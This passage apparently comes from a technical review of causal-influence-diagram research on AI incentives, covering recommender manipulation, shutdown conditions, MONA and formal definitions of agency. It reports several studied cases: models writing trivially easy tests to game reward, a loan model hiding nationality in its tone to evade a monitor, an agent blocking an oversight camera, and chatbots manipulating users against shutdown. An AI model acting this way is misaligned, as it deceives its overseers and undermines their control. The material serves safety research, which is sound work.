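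In one of the paper's examples, an agent fetches an ice cream. A long path gives a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts on the way. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. If the objective assumes that the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, the agent takes the long path and earns 1. It can still respond to the person's position, so if the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short path.

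In the recommender example, the result depends on which opinions are used to calculate the objective. The table gives the expected clicks for each post under three assumptions about those opinions. The last column shows how many users the chosen post actually polarises.

| Opinions assumed by the objective | Political post | Apolitical post | Post chosen | Users actually polarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
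| As after the apolitical post (20% polarised) | 0.42 | 0.48 | Apolitical | 20% |
| As at the start, if half of users are polarised | 0.60 | 0.45 | Political | 80% |
| As after the political post (80% polarised) | 0.78 | 0.42 | Political | 80% |

With the first objective, actual clicks fall from 0.78 to 0.48. Farquhar and colleagues call the second a fixed-state intervention, and they point out that rewarding a recommender for clicks predicted from users' original preferences is an example of it. They consider it a rough approximation and prefer to estimate how the delicate variables would develop under a policy the designer trusts.

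Such estimates are difficult when there are several time steps. The robust part of the state, meaning everything that is not delicate, must respond to the chosen action when calculating its effect on utility, but to the default action when calculating its effect on the delicate variables. No single experiment can show both responses. A designer can calculate the objective in a simulator by running both versions with the same noise, but elsewhere the calculation requires further assumptions.

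### Indifference and side effects

In all three rows of the table, the system has no incentive to influence opinion, but in two of them it still polarises 80% of its users. An agent that gains nothing by influencing a variable also gains nothing by protecting it. The system still has other reasons to show political posts, and those posts polarise users as a side effect.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that their method is meant for stable variables, meaning ones that an agent is unlikely to harm unless it is trying to. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. But they accept that stability is hard to prove, and that it fails if, for example, the content a user finds most interesting also happens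 to radicalise them.

Their own simulation is an unstable case. In it, neural networks recommend ten types of article to ten types of user. Users grow more interested in the topics they see, and those who get good recommendations visit more often. The researchers treated interests as delicate but visits as a legitimate target. Over 100 runs of 2,000 steps each, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Interests still drifted, though, as they did to some extent even when the recommendations were random.

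The reply therefore limits what the method can do. It is more convincing for the source code of a reward function, which an agent is unlikely to rewrite by accident, than for the opinions of people who see the agent's output all day. The impact penalty described earlier would address the side effect directly but give the agent an incentive to keep opinions close to a baseline.

### Conditions for safe shutdown

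An AI system that is indifferent to shutdown can also be harmful. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, which became a chapter of Carey's thesis, study a system that acts, may then receive a request to shut down, and decides whether to comply. Let $H = 0$ mean that the human asks for shutdown, and $S = 0$ that the system and any other agents it has created really do shut down. $U$ is the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. They prove that the human's expected utility is at least 0 if three conditions hold:

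- **Obedience:** the system always shuts down if asked, so $P(S = 0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H = 0)) = 1$.
- **Vigilance:** the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be better off with it.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down would not leave the human worse off than neutral on average, so $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

The proof is that whenever the human would expect to do better with shutdown, a vigilant human asks for it and an obedient system complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good. The human therefore does at least as well overall as if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that the human's expected utility from always shutting down is at least 0.

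Obedience alone does not ensure that a chatbot benefits its users. As an invented example, suppose half of a chatbot's users gain 1 unit of utility from a long conversation, the other half lose 2, and shutdown gives 0. If the unhappy users ask it to stop and it does, the average utility is 0.5. If it instead manipulates them so that they never ask, it is still obedient, because it would stop if asked, but the average falls to −0.5.

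Vigilance rules out this kind of manipulation, but it doesn't prevent the chatbot from making itself indispensable. Suppose every user would lose 3 if it were shut down. The unhappy users would lose only 2 by continuing, so they can be vigilant without ever asking it to stop. The average across users is still −0.5, and only caution rules this out.

Path-specific objectives do not guarantee all three conditions. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a method now called causal indifference, which maximises

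$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(H = 1)] + \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(H = 0)],$$

where $R^N$ rewards the system's normal task and $R^S$ rewards shutting down. Both terms set the request by intervention, so the system gains nothing by making shutdown requests more or less likely. It does have a reason to prepare for them, for instance by not creating other agents that would refuse to stop. But Carey and Everitt give a counterexample in which manipulating the human also earns some extra task reward. The system manipulates for that reward, and as a side effect the human sometimes fails to ask for shutdown when they should. The system obeys every request, yet the human's expected utility is −1/4.

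The paper's own algorithm maximises reward subject to the three conditions. It works by construction if some policy meets them all, but checking vigilance and caution requires knowing the human's utility function, and a designer who knew that could build a system to maximise it instead. Suggested approximations include having AI advisers debate the system's plans in front of the human, or favouring actions with small or reversible effects. It is unclear whether any of these comes close enough, since the theorem requires the human to be vigilant with probability 1. The guarantee also covers only the overall balance of good and harm, so a system could meet all three conditions while curing cancer and manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

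### Removing the incentive to plan ahead

An agent trained on long tasks can learn to do something now that will let it collect undeserved reward later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose removing the paths from an action to later rewards. In their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, training scores each action only by its immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to take useful first steps, but only if the overseer can see why they are useful.

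The paper uses a causal influence diagram to prove that an agent trained in this way has no control incentive on future states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has one on all of them. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval score, for example by misleading the overseer. Under the theorem, it also has a control incentive on the current state, which is odd because the agent observes this state before acting and so can no longer affect it. The paper's informal explanation, that the agent would gain by controlling the variable directly, fits value of control better than an instrumental control incentive.

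They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, two of which used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash:

- **Writing code.** The model first writes tests and then a program, which earns reward for passing those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA it earned lower rewards, but its programs did better on the separate tests. Each method had ten runs.
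- **Reviewing loans.** The model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality and then decides using only the rewritten text, while a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the correct decision always matches nationality but matches the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and almost never triggered the monitor. With MONA it got about the best score possible without using nationality.
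- **Pushing boxes.** An agent on a grid should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the task. An agent that planned far ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes in. With MONA it did not.

In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid nationality. They think the model was already reluctant to mention it before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ordinary training rewards hidden signals than that the monitor caused the hiding.

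In another variation, an overseer no longer predicted whether a summary would be useful. Instead, a separate, frozen model received the summary and made a loan decision, which determined approval. The trained model again learned to signal nationality. Because approval now depended on the summary's actual consequences, there was again a path from the summary through the loan decision to the reward.

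The method's main drawback is that the agent cannot learn good strategies if the overseer does not see their value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, which experts at first thought was a mistake. The method also does not prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing a program that only contains the expected answers. The researchers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 because they considered better monitoring sufficient for those systems.

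### Diagrams drawn by language models

In all these designs, a person draws the diagram and changes how the system learns. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), Hahm, Jin and colleagues instead ask a language model to diagram its own task, without changing its training or objective. Before acting, the model lists the relevant circumstances, its possible actions and its aims, and connects them with arrows. They then add the diagram to its prompt as text, with instructions to find the current step in it and anticipate the consequences of acting. The model can revise the diagram after each step.

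The largest of their three benchmarks, RedCode-Exec, contains 4,050 requests to run or write harmful code. They compared their method with a basic prompt and with one that tells the model to put safety first. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused and the percentage in which the harmful code achieved its purpose.

| Model | Refused: basic | Refused: safety prompt | Refused: diagram | Harm done: basic | Harm done: safety prompt | Harm done: diagram |
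|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8 | 30.8 | 46.9 | 69.9 | 54.2 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.9 | 26.0 | 48.2 | 73.1 | 45.7 | 33.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.1 | 42.3 | 50.7 | 64.4 | 42.9 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3 | 22.3 | 34.8 | 73.4 | 59.9 | 52.1 |

The diagram helped every model, but the harmful code still succeeded in 34% to 52% of cases, depending on the model. All four models date from 2024, so the rates may differ for newer ones.

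Hahm and colleagues tested agents that operate a phone on 35 risky and 35 harmless tasks from MobileSafetyBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 86% of the risky tasks when using a causal influence diagram. But GPT-4o and Claude completed up to 14% fewer of the harmless tasks, mainly because they stopped to ask permission before reading text messages. The gain over existing safety prompts was smaller on AgentHarm, which has 176 harmful and 176 benign tasks.

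These results show that drawing a diagram can make a model more careful, but they do not test the theorems about incentives. The software checks each diagram for structural errors, such as cycles and disconnected parts, but it cannot detect incorrect arrows or a missing path to harm.

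## Defining an agent by how its policy adapts

In every diagram so far, the modeller decided in advance which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. If those labels are wrong, so are the conclusions about incentives. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experimental test for the labels, based on what they describe as the first formal causal definition of an agent. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

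### Accidental and adaptive success

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but only by accident, because the rock would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably charge a different price if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to price. The firm charges what it does because of the profit it expects. Kenton and colleagues describe such systems as "moved by reasons", a phrase they borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

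The definition concerns what a system would do if it knew about the change, so a firm that has not yet noticed its customers' new habits is still an agent. The definition is easy to apply to people, because one can tell them that their actions now have different consequences.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that adaptation can also show whether a system's influence on a variable is goal-directed or incidental. Suppose the recommender's designers retrain it whenever users change. With the original click probabilities, political posts get 0.78 clicks because they polarise 80% of users. If they polarised only 10%, they would get 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36 clicks, fewer than the 0.48 for apolitical posts, and the retrained system would switch to apolitical posts. In the version where polarisation reduces clicks, political posts get at least 0.6 clicks and apolitical ones 0.3, so no change in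 how posts affect opinions would alter the policy. The policy therefore adapts only in the original version, where polarisation is a means to more clicks.

### Earlier definitions

Dennett's account starts from how an observer predicts a system's behaviour. In his physical stance, the observer uses the laws of physics and what the system is made of. In his intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss when each stance is useful. Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, which a desire to reach the ground would not explain. The intentional stance is more useful for the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo, because a mechanical description of the network is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas its goal, to win at Go,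 takes a few words to state.

Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues with occasional errors. Let $M_d$ be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all devices, and $M_g$ its probability averaged over all goals. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

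The method was tested on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the calculation gave odds of about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation found that it was almost certainly a device, and after 100 random steps the probability that it was an agent was 0.08. The result also depended on which agents the observer considered possible. For example, when the triangle changed its target halfway, it counted as an agent only if the calculation allowed for changes of goal.

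Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. One is that a system with only a few possible behaviours leaves nothing to compress, so describing it by a goal saves no space. The formulas used for the grid make this vivid. Suppose an animal repeatedly goes left or right from the same spot, and its possible goals are the left side and the right side. If it has gone right $k$ times in $n$ trials, both kinds of description give its behaviour the same probability,

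$$M_d = M_g = \frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}},$$

so the probability that it is an agent stays at exactly one half, even if it has gone right a thousand times in a row.

The other objection is that the calculation uses only what the system actually does, so it may count a system as an agent when its behaviour is optimal only by accident, as with the rock. This is less serious if the record happens to include changes in circumstances. Once food has moved from the right to the left, an animal that seeks food behaves differently from one that goes right out of habit, and the calculation can distinguish them. Kenton and colleagues' definition makes such changes part of the test, so it doesn't depend on whether the record happens to include them.

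Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, also defines agents as systems whose behaviour adapts to achieve an objective. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition under the name "functional agency" and connects it to a 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth and colleagues, an early work in cybernetics. Kenton and colleagues consider their definition either an alternative to the cybernetic and intentional accounts or an elaboration of them, depending on how one interprets those accounts. The main difference from simple feedback is that the policy itself must change when actions have different effects. A thermostat responds to the temperature, but its rule would stay the same if the heater began to cool the room.

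Decision theory and economics define an agent as something that chooses a policy to optimise an objective. The new definition is consistent with this but does not require the modeller to know beforehand who is choosing or what they want.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it does not.

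If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by staying on course when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.$$

Choosing left gives 0.30. If the cheese moves so that $q = 0.1$, choosing right gives only 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30, and a mouse that knows this goes left. In general, the probability of getting the cheese by choosing right is

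$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

so right is the better choice if $p$ and $q$ are both above one half or both below it.

| | Cheese usually on the right ($q = 0.9$) | Cheese usually on the left ($q = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse usually stays on course ($p = 0.75$) | Right | Left |
| Mouse usually slips ($p = 0.25$) | Left | Right |

The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice $D$, its new position $X$ and its utility $U$, connected by the edges $D \to X \to U$. Each has a mechanism variable, written with a tilde. $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's decision rule, while $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{U}$ hold the values of $p$ and $q$. Because the best rule depends on both probabilities, the mechanised graph has edges $\tilde{X} \to \tilde{D}$ and $\tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$. These edges run from the consequences of a decision back to the rule for making it,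 opposite to the edges between the ordinary variables. Kenton and colleagues compare this to Scott Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past, through the agent's model of the future.

### How an experimenter can change and measure a mechanism

A single trial cannot reveal a probability or a decision rule, so Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse in the same situation many times. To intervene on a mechanism, the experimenter changes the ice or the usual place of the cheese in every trial, so that the mouse can learn about the change. To measure the decision rule, the experimenter waits until the mouse has finished learning, then records what it does over many more trials. A post-policy intervention, such as lifting the mouse onto the left square, happens in only one trial, after the mouse has finished learning.

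An appendix to the paper uses a choice repeated twice to show where the edges between mechanisms come from. We can apply the argument to the mouse by having it look for cheese on two days. The usual place of the cheese affects whether the mouse finds cheese on the first day, which affects the rule it uses on the second. If we leave out the first day's events, the graph has a direct edge from the first day's cheese mechanism to the second day's rule. We then merge each mechanism with its counterpart on the other day. Observing a merged mechanism means observing it on the second day, while intervening on it means setting it on both days. The result is a single-trial graph with the edge $\tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$.

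This derivation matters because the procedure requires the user to specify which variables are mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the paper for leaving "mechanism" undefined. One can draw essentially the same model of the mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. Carey raises a related objection in a comment on *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022), a summary of the paper on the Alignment Forum. He argues that one must know what counts as a physical system's policy before applying the definition to it, and he doubts that this question has an objective answer. Everitt, one of the paper's authors, agrees that the method relies on dividing mechanism variables from other variables, but replies that repetition provides a natural way to do so.

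His reply works for a laboratory mouse, but less well for systems that do not face the same situation repeatedly. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the summary, *discovering agents*, Roman Leventov adds that people can change their policy after a single event, and that others may anticipate this. A model in which rules stay fixed during each trial leaves out such changes. The answer also depends on which ordinary variables the model includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) emphasises.

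### Finding the edges

Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm constructs the mechanised graph from experiments. It uses leave-one-out causal discovery, which takes each ordered pair of variables $W$ and $V$ and does the following:

1. Intervene to fix every variable except $V$.
2. Change the value of $W$, keeping the others as they are.
3. Draw an edge from $W$ to $V$ if the distribution of $V$ changes for at least one combination of the fixed values.

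Holding everything else fixed blocks every indirect route from $W$ to $V$, so any change in $V$ must be a direct effect of $W$. The method also works when mechanisms influence each other in a cycle, as the worker's and the firm's rules do in the job market.

The mouse example has six variables and therefore 30 ordered pairs. If the experimenter fixes the mouse's position, its choice makes no difference to whether it gets the cheese, so there is no edge from $D$ to $U$. With $q$ fixed at 0.9, changing $p$ from 0.75 to 0.25 makes the mouse switch from right to left, so there is an edge from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$. With $q$ fixed at 0.5, the mouse would have no reason to switch, which is why the algorithm has to try different fixed values. Seven of the 30 pairs have an edge: $D \to X$, $X \to U$, one from each mechanism to its own variable, and the two from $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{U}$ to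 $\tilde{D}$.

### Telling ends from means

The mouse's rule adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse cares about its position only because of the cheese. The algorithm distinguishes the two using terminal mechanism edges, which occur when a decision rule adapts to a variable the agent values for its own sake.

The tests for a terminal edge use a particular kind of intervention, which changes a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its ordinary parents. For example, the experimenter could put the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses. Like any intervention on a mechanism, this applies to every trial, and the mouse knows about it. An edge $\tilde{W} \to \tilde{V}$ is terminal if it passes both of these tests:

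- **Cut off what $W$ affects.** $\tilde{V}$ must still respond to $\tilde{W}$ for some way of making the children of $W$ ignore their parents. If it never does, $W$ mattered only as a means to something else.
- **Cut off what $V$ affects.** $\tilde{V}$ must stop responding to $\tilde{W}$ whenever the children of $V$ ignore their parents. If it still responds, it was not adapting for the sake of its effects.

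The edge $\tilde{X} \to \tilde{D}$ fails the test that cuts off what $X$ affects. If the mouse's chance of getting cheese is the same wherever it stands, the slipperiness of the floor no longer matters, and the mouse stops adapting to the ice. The edge $\tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$ passes this test because $U$ has no children to cut off. It also passes the other test, because a mouse that will land on a random square has no reason to change its choice when the cheese moves.

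To see why we need the test that cuts off $V$'s effects, suppose we replace the mouse with a clockwork toy whose spring makes it turn towards the colder side. A cooling unit sits next to the cheese. When the experimenter moves both from right to left, the toy starts turning left, as the mouse did. But the toy would still turn towards the cold if it landed on a random square regardless of its direction. Its behaviour depends on where the cheese is, but not on what turning that way achieves, so the edge from $\tilde{U}$ to the toy's rule is not terminal.

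### From mechanisms to agents

The second algorithm turns the mechanised graph into a game graph, an influence diagram for one or more agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leads out of its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. The mouse's graph has a single terminal edge, $\tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$, so $D$ is a decision, $U$ is a utility and $X$ is a chance variable. The toy's graph has no terminal edges and hence no agent.

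The algorithm ignores the direction of the terminal edges and assigns all the decisions they connect to the same agent. If the mouse made two moves to reach the same cheese, terminal edges would lead from $\tilde{U}$ to the rules for both moves, so both would be decisions of one agent. In the job market, one terminal edge leads from the worker's utility to the worker's rule, and another from the firm's utility to the firm's rule. The two rules also adapt to each other, but the edges between them are not terminal, so the algorithm finds two agents.

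### Converting a game graph back

The third algorithm goes in the opposite direction, for a modeller who already has a game graph and wants to know what each decision should adapt to. It gives every variable a mechanism. For each decision, it then uses the s-reachability test from the job market example to find which other mechanisms are relevant to the best rule, and draws an edge from each of them to the decision's mechanism. If utility nodes have no children, as in the diagrams so far, an edge is terminal when it comes from the mechanism of one of the same agent's utilities and the decision can affect that utility.

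For the mouse, both $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{U}$ pass the test for relevance, and only the edge from $\tilde{U}$ is terminal, so the algorithm returns the graph that the experiments produced. The result changes if the mouse can see the cheese before it chooses. Let $C$ be the cheese's location, with $q$ as the value of its mechanism. Now $q$ is no longer relevant, because observing $C$ blocks the path. A mouse that usually stays on course should always head for the cheese, however often the cheese is on the right. The direction it chooses depends on where the cheese is, but its rule stays the same. The mouse still counts as an agent because its rule would change if the ice made it slip more often than not, since it would then do best to head away from the cheese.

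Under the assumptions discussed below, converting a game graph to a mechanised graph and back always returns the original. Converting a mechanised graph to a game graph and back may not, because a mechanised graph can contain information that a game graph cannot express. Kenton and colleagues prove that this second round trip returns the original if a game satisfying their assumptions could have produced the graph, and if every mechanism that responds to other mechanisms has at least one incoming terminal edge. The toy fails the second condition. Its rule responds to the cheese's location, but the game graph shows the toy's direction as an ordinary chance variable, and the conversion back draws edges only into decision rules, so the link between the cheese and the toy's rule disappears.

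### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that if a system really is a game with certain decisions, utilities and agents, their first two algorithms together recover it exactly. The proof requires five assumptions:

1. Terminal interests divide neatly between agents. Every decision can affect at least one of its own agent's utilities, each agent's decisions and utilities are all connected, and different agents do not share a utility.
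2. Agents respond optimally to every intervention on a mechanism, in every situation they might face.
3. When several rules are equally good, an agent always picks between them in the same order of preference.
4. Only decision rules have incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

The proof resembles the completeness proofs for incentives. Suppose a path leads from a decision to a utility. The experimenter first makes each variable on the path copy the one before it, so the agent earns 1 by choosing 1. The experimenter then reverses the last step, so the agent earns 1 by choosing 0. An optimal agent changes its rule, which shows the edge from the utility's mechanism. If the experimenter cuts the decision off from its effects, both choices are equally good and the agent keeps its usual preference, so the edge is terminal.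 If a variable is not a utility, its mechanism can't affect anyone's utility once its children are cut off, so no agent responds.

Kenton and colleagues single out the first assumption because it excludes some games that modellers care about, and they describe the others as more benign. For an actual experiment, the second and fifth seem at least as demanding. The fifth requires that decisions, like other variables, can be made to follow an arbitrary rule. A programmer can rewrite any function in a simulation, but nobody can make a real mouse follow an arbitrary rule. Optimal adaptation to every change also requires a great deal of knowledge. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), which adopts the same view of agents, makes this precise by showing that if a policy comes close enough to the optimum under every local change in its environment, one can reconstruct the environment's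 causal graph from the policy alone.

The third assumption can fail simply because of habit. A real mouse that always lands on a random square might still turn towards the cheese, since doing so has no downside. The procedure would then classify the mouse, like the clockwork toy, as not an agent.

The fourth assumption is almost part of the definition, since it says that only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects. When Carey asked about spinal reflexes, which seem to adapt this way without being anyone's decision, Everitt replied that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. On this view, the procedure correctly finds a decision, but the agent behind it may be the process that produced the system.

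Weaker conditions are enough to detect a decision that really exists. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model must include a utility that the decision affects, or a variable between the two, that matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter also needs an intervention that changes the best policy and to which the agent can respond. Moving the cheese from one side to the other meets these conditions, even if the mouse learns slowly and the experimenter can do little else. However, under these conditions the procedure may also label some variables as decisions when they are not.

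### Why agents break the independence of mechanisms

Many methods in causal machine learning assume that the mechanisms of a system are independent, meaning that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. The standard example is altitude and air temperature. Countries differ in how much of their land is high, but the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same in all of them, so a model that has learned the law in one country should work in another.

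The mouse violates both parts. If the experimenter changes the ice or moves the cheese, the mouse's rule changes too. If we know only that an informed mouse goes left, we can infer that exactly one of $p$ and $q$ is below one half, so either the mouse usually slips or the cheese is usually on the left, but not both. A model trained on mice in a laboratory where the cheese is usually on the right would learn that mice go right, and would fail in one where the cheese is usually on the left.

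Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle does not hold for an agent's decision rule, or for any mechanism that is strategically relevant to one. Methods that depend on the principle are therefore suited to systems without agents. The principle is likely to fail for data about society and data from reinforcement learning systems that are still in training. Kenton and colleagues hope that their first algorithm can identify the dependent mechanisms, so that researchers apply these methods only where the principle holds.

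Dependence between mechanisms is not enough to show that an agent is present. The toy's rule depends on where the cheese is, just as the mouse's does, and only the tests for a terminal edge distinguish the two rules.

### From a definition to an experiment

Nobody appears to have published an implementation of the three algorithms for real or simulated systems. The examples in *Discovering Agents* are thought experiments, in which Kenton and colleagues work out what optimal agents would do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes the approach as theoretical and not applicable in practice. Everitt largely accepts this. In the LessWrong discussion, he writes that an algorithm listing all the agents in an environment is "not possible, at least not yet", and that the work is mainly valuable because the experiment could be run in principle. Carey also sees that the definition makes things clearer,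 but thinks it mostly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

The closest working code seems to be that of *unsupervised agent discovery*, a LessWrong post that takes a different approach. It looks for groups of variables that interact with the rest of the world only through a set of inputs and outputs, which form a boundary called a Markov blanket. The program groups variables that carry information about each other, then checks whether the inputs and outputs account for nearly all the dependence between variables inside the boundary and those outside it. It needs only recorded data. The post mentions Kenton and colleagues' interventions as a promising alternative but leaves them out of scope.

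In the post's simulations, the agents are simple controllers that share an environment. Agents that interact tend to merge into one, and so do separate solar panels that respond to the sun in the same way. But the program does not test for adaptation. A controller with a fixed rule can have a clear boundary and count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues' definition would exclude it, because its rule would stay the same if its actions had different effects.

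## How a wrong diagram or a different choice of variables changes the answer

Rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones might stop it from manipulating its users. Everitt and colleagues drew a diagram of such a system and concluded that it has no incentive to influence users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues later pointed out that the same diagram also fits a system whose policy does depend on how its posts change opinions. The problem is that the diagram leaves out something the conclusion depends on, not that the theorem about incentives is wrong.

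### Rewarding predicted clicks

In the redesigned system, a separate model estimates how likely a user is to click on each post. The diagram has one node for the user's original opinion and another for their opinion after seeing the posts. The recommender observes a model of the original opinion, and the recommender's utility depends only on that model and the posts it chooses. The posts still affect the later opinion, but no path leads from that opinion to the utility, so the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on it. The diagram does admit such an incentive on predicted clicks, which gives the recommender a reason to choose posts that suit the user.

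Whether the redesign works depends on where the click model comes from. Designers commonly train such models on records of past users. Those users had seen the posts before they clicked, so the records include the posts' effects on their opinions.

In the running example, political posts polarise 80% of users and get 0.78 clicks, while apolitical posts get 0.48. A click model trained on past users who responded this way will reward the recommender for showing political posts. If political posts had polarised only 10% of past users, they would have got 0.36 clicks, and a recommender trained on the resulting model would show apolitical posts. A click model based on users' original opinions, like the fixed-state objective described earlier, would predict 0.60 clicks for political posts and 0.45 for apolitical posts if half of users start out polarised, however much the posts change opinions.

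| Users polarised by political posts | Predicted from past users (political, apolitical) | Post chosen | Predicted from original opinions (political, apolitical) | Post chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.78, 0.48 | Political | 0.60, 0.45 | Political |
| 10% | 0.36, 0.48 | Apolitical | 0.60, 0.45 | Political |

Both systems fit the diagram, and in the first row they behave identically. Only the mechanised graph distinguishes them. For the click model trained on past users, the graph has a link from the mechanism for later opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks, and a link from the mechanism for predicted clicks to the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues take this path as a sign that the recommender influences its users in a goal-directed way.

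Everitt and colleagues partly foresaw this problem. They warned that the click model must predict what the original user would click on, unaffected by earlier posts, and suggested training it to predict clicks on posts offered individually. That training would not be enough in the running example, where a single post changes the user's opinion before the user decides whether to click. The warning also appears only in their text, so a reader who sees only the diagram cannot tell which system it describes.

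Calling the recommender "goal-directed" may be too strong if the designers train the click model once and never update it. Polarising current users then doesn't increase the reward, because the model's predictions stay the same however those users' opinions change. The recommender shows them political posts because polarised users clicked on such posts in the past. It still passes the test of adaptation, because its policy would have been different if past users had been different. If the designers keep retraining the click model on new users, polarising them can increase the reward later.

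### When to trust the graph

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical analysis of incentives is reliable only if decision rules are the only mechanisms with incoming links from other mechanisms. The theorems treat every function except the decision rule as given. If one of those functions would have been different in other circumstances, the policy can adapt through it by a route that the ordinary diagram does not show. Kenton and colleagues think the condition is often reasonable, since modellers commonly assume independent mechanisms anyway. They also suggest that the graphical criteria might be extended to cover dependent mechanisms.

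A designer can check the condition by asking, for each function in the diagram, whether the function would have been different if users had behaved differently. A program that counts clicks passes, but a click model trained on past users fails. Any reward that comes from a learned model could fail for the same reason.

A diagram can also mislead by treating a policy as an ordinary decision. Eric Langlois and Everitt studied agents whose actions a human can override, and drew an arrow from the override to the agent's policy. A reader could take this to mean that the agent sees each override before it acts. Kenton and colleagues replace the arrow with a link between mechanisms. Suppose a robot earns 10 by taking a fast route, 6 by taking a slow route and 0 if a person stops it. If people stop it half the time on the fast route and never on the slow route, the fast route earns 5 on average,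 so a robot trained under these conditions will take the slow route. The robot's policy depends on how often people intervene, although the robot never knows beforehand whether they will.

### The actor and the critic

In 2019, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether influence diagrams are a reliable way to analyse incentives. Kenton and colleagues, who cite his objection from private communication, trace it to a plausible but mistaken diagram of an actor-critic system. In this common reinforcement learning design, the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those estimates to choose an action.

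Suppose the recommender works this way, in the version where only opinion affects clicks (0.9 if the user is polarised, 0.3 if not). The critic should then estimate 0.78 clicks for the political post and 0.42 for the apolitical one. Let $A$ be the post, $S$ the user's opinion, $R$ the reward (1 for a click) and $Q$ the critic's list of estimates. The actor's utility is the estimate for the post it shows, $Y = Q(A)$. The critic's utility is

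$$W = -(R - Y)^2,$$

which is highest on average when its estimate for that post equals the true click rate.

The system as a whole shows political posts because they polarise users, who then click, but a diagram that treats the critic as the sole agent misses this incentive. Such a diagram draws the actor's choice as a chance variable, which seems reasonable because the actor only follows advice. The critic's estimates then affect its utility only through $Y$. The post affects opinion, opinion affects clicks, and clicks affect the critic's utility, but the post, opinion and clicks do not descend from the critic's estimates. The diagram therefore admits no instrumental control incentive on opinion or clicks.

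The diagram wrongly treats the actor's rule as fixed. If political posts polarised 20% of users and apolitical posts 80%, the critic's two estimates would swap and the actor would show apolitical posts. The supposed chance variable's mechanism changes with the critic's rule, so the diagram fails the condition for trusting it.

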